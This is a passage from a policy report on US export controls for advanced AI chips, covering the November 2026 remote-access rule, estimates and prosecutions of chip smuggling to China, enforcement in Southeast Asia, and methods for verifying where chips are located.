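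### The data-centre rule of November 2026

BIS announced the rule in the middle of that month, and it took effect on 19 November. As an interim final rule, it was binding immediately, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The bureau's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. WilmerHale takes the unusual credit as a sign of disagreement within the government.

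BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the rule's main provision, section 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide on each application individually.

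#### What 12 million TPP means

TPP counts operations in trillions a second. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it is half as fast, but the bit length doubles, so the result is the same. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96. A data centre can therefore provide 757 H100s to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold, and the 758th requires a licence. The National Law Review makes the same calculation for other hardware:

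| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At release prices, 758 H100s would cost about $26 million. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would take 38 days to complete a training run of 10^24 operations and about 105 years for one of 10^27. The threshold is therefore far below what a developer needs to train the largest models. It is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that each customer could have bought every year without a licence under the abandoned Biden rule. Such a low threshold makes sense if the aim is to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and BIS gives both as reasons.

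The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, whatever the size of the data centre. A data centre with 100,000 chips may not need a licence if Chinese companies use only 500 of its H100s, while a small data centre that serves only Chinese customers may need one.

#### Linked sites and indirect customers

Sites count together if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by dividing its chips among several buildings. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them crossing the threshold. Those chips would be poorly suited to training one large model but would work quite well for running many copies of a finished one. It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the computing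 power used by separate Chinese customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

Suppliers have to look beyond the data centre to its customers, and sometimes to those customers' own customers. If a cloud company in Singapore rents chips to a French developer that uses them to train a model for a company in Beijing, the computing power counts as supplied for the Beijing company. Holland & Knight notes that the same applies if the developer merely provides models to a Chinese company, as many ordinary AI businesses could.

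Before shipping, the supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, the supplier must resolve the doubt or cancel the shipment. If the supplier ships without doing this, BIS presumes that it knew about the forbidden use. So the data centre has to share customer information to get chips, and BIS can obtain that information from the supplier without sending anyone abroad.

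#### When the use changes after delivery

A data centre might buy chips for local customers and later rent them to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips never leave their racks. Whoever has the chips at the time must get the licence, including an owner that took no part in the original import. This considerably extends the idea of an export, and it allows BIS to claim control over a chip's location and use for as long as the chip remains in service.

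American export rules can still apply to products assembled abroad. They usually ignore controlled American parts worth up to a quarter of the product's value, but companies can't rely on that allowance if they know of a prohibited use.

Data centres that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS hasn't defined "significant" here, although it probably means the same 12 million TPP. An operator without a licence faces "future export restrictions", but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says the rule doesn't specify what happens if BIS fails to grant one in time. Shipments already on their way on 19 November have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

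#### The countries that now need licences

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries and can add others to the list. When it reviews an application, it will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. With these five additions, exports of the chips to about 45 countries require a licence regardless of the user.

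BIS treats the United Arab Emirates more favourably. Most deliveries there also need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them, and none is needed if the recipient and every user are on a list of approved companies. The Emirates had negotiated better access earlier in the year, so the licence list reflects diplomacy as well as the risk of diversion.

#### Exceptions

American companies can take chips to the five newly listed countries without a licence if their suppliers file monthly reports. The reports list the companies involved, the destination, the product, its TPP, and the number of chips. Over time, they could give BIS a useful record of where American firms keep their chips, though it would cover only new deliveries to those five countries.

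That exemption doesn't extend to the data-centre provision. An American company with a site in Malaysia needs a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers there. But the provision applies only to foreign data centres. The National Law Review concludes that it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them. The Virginia data centre that Chinese inspectors have no right to enter could therefore still rent computing power to a Chinese company without breaking this rule.

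Companies may also provide unlimited computing power for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement and the system doesn't generate new content. This should help Chinese shopping and video companies. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule's introduction gives operators of such systems only 90 days before they need a licence, while the rule itself exempts them.

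### Whether foreign operators will comply

The legal authority for the data-centre provision is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought Congress needed to give it power over cloud services. Congress hadn't passed the bill when BIS issued the rule. BIS attaches the duty to the chips and calls a change of use a transfer, which lets it avoid openly regulating the service. A court might not accept this, but American law exempts export controls from most of the usual procedures for challenging regulations, so a company would struggle to get a court to decide.

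BIS also claims that some past rentals were illegal. It reads the words "for an entity" as having covered rented chips since 2023 if a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claim contestable, and it is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice that computing services were outside the regulations. Companies that relied on that advice now have to decide whether to report rentals they reasonably thought were legal.

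Even with clear authority, BIS couldn't enter a data centre in Johor and switch off a Chinese customer's chips. Its main power over the operator is to withhold the next delivery or put the operator on the Entity List. For a cloud company that needs each new generation of Nvidia chips to stay competitive, that threat could be as effective as Britain's threat to deny coal and insurance to neutral ships. An operator set up to serve one Chinese customer until its current chips wear out has much less to lose.

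BIS has also threatened host states that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. These penalties would hurt governments that want more data centres, and could persuade them to enforce the rule themselves. But the penalties might also cause the kind of resentment that weakened American re-export controls under CoCom.

### Arguments over the rule

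BIS argues that the rule closes a gap that made the older controls inconsistent. Refusing to sell chips to a Chinese company because it might train models for weapons design or cyberattacks achieves little if the company can train the same models on rented chips in Malaysia. The chips' owner can cut off a dangerous customer during training, but once training is finished, the customer can copy the model to China and keep it even after losing access to the chips.

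Nvidia lobbied against limits on remote access, saying they would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal. Chinese customers may turn to Huawei's chips or to smuggled ones, and the United States would lose the revenue and its ability to end the service. The trade group SIA (2024) had earlier argued more broadly that American chip companies earn more than 80 per cent of their sales abroad and need that income for research. The argument is weaker while AI chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else. It would be stronger if supply caught up with demand or Huawei became a serious competitor outside China.

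The policy is also hard to reconcile with the H200 licences. BIS may let a Chinese company own thousands of H200s in Beijing, while a Malaysian operator needs a licence to rent that company 758 of them. Rented capacity often consists of Blackwell chips, which American companies still can't sell to China. That would justify stricter treatment of Blackwell chips, but the threshold is measured in TPP and doesn't distinguish them from chips that China may buy.

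The rule gives an American agency a say over who may rent machines located in a host state. Singapore's government said in 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to take them into account. Malaysia has been more accommodating. It began requiring permits for re-exports of American AI chips in July 2025. In November 2026, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures would give a local authority that can legally enter the buildings some of the information that BIS now seeks through suppliers.

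Allies have complaints too. Holland & Knight singles out Israel, whose chip designers can't qualify for one of the two kinds of approval that let a factory transfer their advanced chips without a licence. Those designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already granted them the other kind.

China has copied the method. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products that contain even small amounts of Chinese rare earths or are made with Chinese rare-earth technology. Rare earths are metals used throughout the electronics industry, and China refines most of the world's supply. China suspended the rule for a year the following month, during a trade truce with the United States. If both powers claim authority over goods made abroad, a company in a third country could need permission from each to finish a single product.

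### The bills in Congress

A new administration can easily reverse its predecessor's rules, as happened with the Biden rule, so some members of Congress want to put the controls into law. In December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding three bills to the annual defence bill. According to Eastland, he was the last legislator whose consent the plan needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for more than half a century. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill, but by late 2026 Nvidia had lost much of its support in Congress because of American suspicions about Megaspeed.

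The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The H200, a generation older, would remain available under licence. The White House added provisions to the act against remote access to chips in foreign data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. If these provisions become law, they could remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority over rented chips. A companion bill, the Chip Security Act, covers tracking chips' location after export.

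The Match Act would give American officials a period to negotiate with allies over stricter limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. If the talks failed, the administration would have to impose the limits on allied companies itself. The Dutch company ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, would be among the companies most affected. An earlier draft would have stopped it from servicing some of the machines it had already sold there. The version Scott approved would let it continue servicing them with American permission.

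## How many chips are diverted, and how

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026), the most detailed public study of the subject, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is a third of the country's compute and 3 per cent of the world's. The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI used two methods, one starting from known cases of diversion and the other from the market for smuggled chips inside China.

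### Counting from known cases

Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the total. No court has established how many chips reached China in either case.

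Epoch AI therefore discounts the allegations before using them. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, reached China. It then subtracts roughly another fifth to account for false or exaggerated reports. At the midpoints of those assumptions, about 153,000 H100-equivalents remain.

The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of the total, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a note to the same report gives 10 to 60. Dividing the 153,000 by different detection rates shows how much depends on this choice:

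| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of the diversion side has a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so varying the detection rate alone could produce almost the entire range.

A detection rate of 25 per cent may be too low if big schemes are easier to notice than small ones. It implies that about 460,000 H100-equivalents went undetected. That would take three more schemes as large as the one alleged at Super Micro, or some 260 the size of a Texas case in which 1,776 chips are thought to have reached China. But prosecutors often bring charges long after the shipments, and the tally has grown since April. In October 2026 they charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian firm, with conspiring to smuggle more than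 $300 million worth of servers. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that *The Information* has alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed moved around 240,000 chips into China, which Reuters could not verify. Some of those chips may already be in Epoch AI's count.

### Counting from the Chinese market

Selling chips under US export controls is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise and talk to reporters. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. One dealer described an order for 2,000 chips.

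Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of dealers by how many chips each one sells. It assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025. It also assumes that each dealer sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when the United States had stopped sales of the H20 and demand for smuggled chips jumped. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The estimate is weakest on sales per dealer, where the assumed range is almost sixtyfold.

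Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion side. This narrows the interval and raises its lower bound to 290,000, higher than that of either estimate alone. The narrower interval is justified only if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. But several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and a server diverted through Super Micro's customer could be the same one a reporter later saw on sale in China. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, a slightly stronger claim than its own interval supports.

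Earlier estimates are lower but overlap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly small. It later put the figure for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) based this partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities in the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000 chips, but Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would provide.

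Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, two thirds more than in 2024, while the total computing power of smuggled chips tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000. By 2025, about half of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

### What trade records add

Customs data provide a check that doesn't rely on indictments or dealers. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia over 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap, because a smuggler has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs. At the H100's release price, $3.2 billion would buy about 94,000 chips. At the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case, it would buy 180,000 H100-equivalents, just over a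 quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. But ordinary Malaysian servers sold through Hong Kong could account for some of the gap, because customs offices usually record imports by where goods were made and exports by where they went next.

Researchers who look for individual shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its count would miss chips that competent smugglers left unnamed.

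### How the chips get out

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that use them. Many others pass through server makers, a few large distributors and then a wide network of resellers, as Avellar and Grunewald describe. A smuggler needs a place in that chain and a plausible claim to be the final user.

#### Super Micro

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men over the diversion of servers made by Super Micro. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that they had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The company allegedly received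 the servers from Taiwan, then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. Prosecutors say most of those goods went to China, but they specify only at least $510 million worth, shipped between late April and mid-May 2025. At Epoch AI's conversion rate for the case, that would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

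Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025. According to the indictment, the conspirators had filled it with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly reused some of them to deceive a Commerce Department inspector, after Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded the brokers moving them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

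Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to three conspiracy charges and to obstructing justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the others remain allegations. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, as Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which denies knowing about the scheme.

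#### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed is that it imported more chips than Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Bloomberg reported, in figures that Epoch AI quotes, that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but some may have been waiting for installation, which commonly takes a quarter or two. Because outsiders know so little, Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to 50,000 were diverted.

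The American inquiry began in 2024. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records to Megaspeed in May 2025, and a month later Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later, on 23 November 2026. By then, reports of a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had led senior officials to complain publicly about the delay. BIS also listed six companies it linked to Megaspeed, including its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix.

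A listing is a much weaker finding than a conviction. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not say that Megaspeed had diverted anything. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, as does the e-commerce group Alibaba, whose Singapore unit is also listed.

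#### Operation Gatekeeper

The Texas case, which prosecutors called Operation Gatekeeper, is much smaller but has the clearest legal outcome. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s over about seven months. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the scheme, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*.

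Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and described them on shipping papers as adapters and computer servers, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The local prosecutor called the case the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China, while $160 million would buy about 4,700 chips at the H100's release price. The reported value of a smuggling case can therefore greatly exceed the value of the chips delivered.

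### What BIS has to work with

BIS's budget was about $191 million a year in fiscal 2024 and 2025. The administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully make up for the bureau's underfunding and outdated technology. The request is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment.

BIS posts only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and for years one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia. In fiscal 2023 the bureau completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks, visits to confirm that goods are with the user named in the paperwork. That total covers all the products it controls, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. The IAEA carries out about twice as many verification activities a year for nuclear material alone.

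More visits would help only if the inspectors could recognise a replica. A lack of money also doesn't explain why BIS took so long to list Megaspeed, since a listing costs little once officials have the evidence. The delay looks more like a political choice than a shortage of staff. Before that November, BIS had added nobody to the Entity List for more than a year and had held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

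### What Malaysia and Singapore enforce

Malaysia requires permits for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country, and customs officers have begun to enforce the rule. On 5 June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport. On 15 October they seized another 30, worth about $12 million, which the sender had falsely declared as electronic components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials suspect the same syndicate was behind five attempts in total. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the total value of the seizures at just over $25 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the gap in the trade records.

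Malaysia can't fully check compliance with the permit rule, because it requires no licence to import the chips and so doesn't know how many should still be in the country. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026. He asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he had said in November he couldn't see what law he could use to investigate Speedmatrix if it bought chips for its own data centres. His ministry added that nobody had cleared the company.

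The data centre disclosure duties that Johari announced on 12 November would fill part of this gap, though only for chips under American control. They were not yet law at the end of that month. A wider data centre bill should reach parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Firms that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the machines, and many operators have promised their customers confidentiality.

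The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Strict enforcement would therefore be expensive for Malaysia, while most of the benefit would go to the United States.

Singapore doesn't enforce unilateral American export controls, but it does use fraud law to prosecute people who lie to suppliers about who will use their servers. In early 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the users of some $390 million of equipment, according to Fortune (2025). By late 2026 its police had charged four people and four companies in such cases, and Megaspeed was under investigation. Fraud charges would probably work less well against a scheme in which the supplier's own managers took part, as prosecutors allege at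 Super Micro, because a court would have to decide whether anyone deceived the supplier.

Cooperation between the governments has been poor. Singapore said in November 2026 that it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States during its 2025 inquiry. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore also complained about Super Micro's cooperation, though the company says it was responsive. Investigations need both the sales records held by the United States and the transit countries' legal power to search.

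### Nvidia's position

Nvidia told *The Information* that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. That is hard to reconcile with two guilty pleas, or with Nvidia's own decision to stop selling to Megaspeed.

A more defensible version of the claim is that diversion is small compared with Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI's median estimate supports this, since 3 per cent of the world's compute would not change the company's market much. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia also argues diverted servers have short useful lives, because their owners get no official support or software updates. Chinese buyers seem less worried about this, since Epoch AI finds that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times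 the manufacturer's price, and few people would pay that for hardware they expected to fail soon.

### What a 3 per cent leak means for denial

The amount of compute smuggled relative to what the rival would otherwise have is a better measure of how well denial works than the smuggled share of world compute. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggling added 59 per cent to the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies openly owned. The increase is 26 per cent at the lower end of the interval and more than 100 per cent at the upper end.

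If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, having 59 per cent more compute puts a developer about five months ahead. The lower end of the interval gives two and a half months and the upper end nearly ten. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of smuggling, because they treat the smuggled chips as one pool, whereas dealers have sold them to many separate buyers. At the same threefold rate, a 25-fold shortage of compute sets a developer back almost three years, so a leak of this size weakens denial but does not defeat it.

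Licensed American sales could easily matter more than smuggling. By May 2026 the United States had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips to China. If all of them were H200s and all had arrived, they would have added more computing power in six months than smugglers are thought to have supplied in two years.

Smuggling also raises the buyer's costs. A Chinese developer that pays twice the normal price gets half as many chips for its budget, and it can't count on the next delivery. Supporters of denial can fairly consider that a partial success, even when the chips arrive.

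### What it means for a mutual limit

The same leak would be disastrous for a mutual limit. Running together at 40 per cent of peak speed, 660,000 hidden H100-equivalents would reach 10^27 operations, the loosest threshold in the treaty proposals, in 44 days. At the same speed, 290,000 would take about 100 days.

The calculation can also start from what the parties would tolerate. If they want any secret training run above the threshold to take at least a year, which would give inspectors time to find it, the permitted leak is tiny:

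| Compute threshold (operations) | Hidden H100-equivalents that reach it in a year | Share of a 20 million world stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 0.4% |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 0.04% |
| 10^25 | 790 | 0.004% |
| 10^24 | 79 | 0.0004% |

A 3 per cent leak is about eight times the loosest of these thresholds and thousands of times the strictest.

Chips now reach China partly because the Chinese authorities have no reason to stop them, so today's leakage rate doesn't predict how much cheating would occur under an agreement. A government that had accepted a limit could outlaw the dealers and require every owner to register, and private smuggling might then fall sharply. The remaining danger would be concealment by the state itself, which has warehouses, soldiers and secrecy laws that private brokers lack.

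Chips already smuggled into China would complicate an agreement from the first day, because sales records place many of them in Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore and so can't show how many China should declare. If China reported 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, American officials could not tell from the present evidence whether it was hiding another million. The range between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Chinese companies openly own.

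## Checking that declared chips are where they should be

Sales records list many smuggled chips as being in Malaysia or Singapore because hardly anyone checks where a chip is after it is sold. A check starts with the owner declaring the chip's serial number and address to a control authority. The authority then has to confirm that the chip exists, that it is the one on the register, and that it is at the declared address.

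Avellar and Grunewald compare several methods that they think the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate on-site inspections, random return requests and delay-based checks as highly effective, video as moderately effective, and document tracing as weak. BIS, exporters or outside auditors could carry out most of these checks, although the United States doesn't yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

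| Method | What a pass shows | Access needed | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | A chip's papers match its licence | Company records | Staff time | Forged papers, later resale |
| On-site inspection | The sampled chips were there that day | Entry to the server room | High, for travel and trained staff | Replicas, removal after the visit |
| Fixed cameras | The equipment in view hasn't moved | Permanent devices inside | Mostly installation | Faked video, chips hidden inside cases |
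| Guided video | Staff can show the sampled chips on request | A live tour | An auditor's time | Faked video, replicas |
| Random return | The owner can produce a named chip quickly | The chip itself, for some days | Couriers, storage, spare chips | Swapped serial numbers |
| Delay-based check | The chip is within some distance of a known point | A network connection | Under $1 million once, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | Chips in transit or switched off, slow networks |

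### Documents and the missing inventory

An auditor traces a chip through contracts, customs filings, shipping papers and warehouse records to the building where it ends up. The parties, quantities and destinations should match the licence at every step. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading.

Document tracing catches careless exporters, but a determined smuggler can forge the papers. Even accurate papers may not cover later sales, since a buyer can lawfully receive a server and resell it the next week. A foreign company holds the records of that resale, and BIS may need the local government's help to get them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see document tracing mainly as a way to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers.

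Any inspection also needs a list of what should be on the site. BIS has licence applications and export filings, which show how much a customer has received over time but not what it holds now. Its general record-keeping rules don't require owners to keep inventory logs. Only data-centre operators with a special advance approval must keep them and report twice a year.

Without such a list, an inspector can accurately count the chips in a building and still not know whether any are missing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's deployed chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But Nvidia had catalogued about 50,000 fewer chips than Megaspeed was reported to have imported.

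### Inspectors and cameras

Before an on-site inspection, the owner sends a list of serial numbers and a plan of the racks. Inspectors then choose chips at random and compare their numbers with the list. This check could have missed the deception in the Super Micro case, where the warehouse held non-working replicas with genuine serial-number stickers.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and looking for signs that someone has moved the labels. A smuggler can move a label with a hair dryer, so a stronger test is attestation, in which a chip proves its identity using a secret key stored inside it. With the machine switched on, the inspector sends it a random number, and the chip returns an answer that only the right key could produce. To fake this answer, a smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip.

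Inspections are expensive. Dividing the IAEA's safeguards budget by its yearly number of verification activities gives roughly €50,000 to €67,000 per activity. This is a crude estimate, because the budget also pays for laboratories and analysts, but the expense may explain why Avellar and Grunewald would reserve inspections for risky exports and suspicious cases.

Fixed cameras can monitor chips between visits, which only show where the chips were on one day. The IAEA uses such cameras to monitor nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled ones at missile-engine test stands. In a data centre, each camera would have its own secret key, so the authority could tell which camera made a recording. Each camera would also be in view of another, and laser scanners could detect movement across a boundary around the racks.

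The main danger is that AI can now generate convincing live video of a compliant server room. The laser scanners help because a cheat would have to fake their readings as well as the video. Suitable cameras may also be hard to get, since the IAEA's tamper-resistant ones aren't on general sale. A camera shows only the outside of a server, so it can miss the removal of chips from inside.

If the owner won't accept permanent cameras, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives instructions over a live link. The auditor might ask the employee to open a certain rack or hold up a code. Unpredictable requests make faking harder, but the auditor still can't touch anything. The auditor also can't tell from images of a server room which country it is in, and so relies on location data attached to the video, which a skilled cheat could forge.

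### Asking for a chip back

An authority can also pick a serial number at random and tell the owner to send in that chip. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it by an established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would check that the chip was genuine and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

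Inspectors don't need to enter the data centre, so an owner with commercial secrets may prefer this to a visit. But the embassy needs secure storage and people who can recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few risky places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

A smuggler might still fetch a chip within the 48-hour deadline, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. The request works best when the missing chips have gone to many buyers and nobody can quickly find a particular serial number. A single company that holds all the chips and expects such requests could more easily produce the right one in time.

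### Timing a reply

A delay-based check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, and works in four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the register.
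4. The authority multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of light. The chip can't be farther away than that.

The random number prevents an owner from recording an old reply and using it again, and the signature shows which chip answered.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, where the landmark is. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a message there and back covers 5,200 km. Light in a vacuum takes slightly more than 17 milliseconds to travel that far. If the chip replies within 17 milliseconds, it therefore cannot be in Shenzhen.

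Real signals are usually slower. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, put the speed in optical fibre at about two thirds of the speed of light, so each kilometre adds 10 microseconds to the round trip. Even over a straight cable, a reply from Shenzhen would take 26 milliseconds. If an authority were sure that the signal had travelled by fibre, it could accept any faster reply. But radio links can approach the speed of light in a vacuum, so 17 milliseconds is the safer limit.

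That limit doesn't rule out all of China. Sanya, on the island of Hainan, is only about 1,970 km from Johor, so excluding it requires a reply within 13 milliseconds. A chip in Jakarta could meet either limit, so a quick reply can rule out a forbidden location but can't confirm that the chip is in the right place. Using more landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be. A reply within one millisecond puts the chip less than 150 km from the landmark. An authority would need about that precision in Hanoi because the city is so close to the Chinese border.

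#### Why a slow reply proves little

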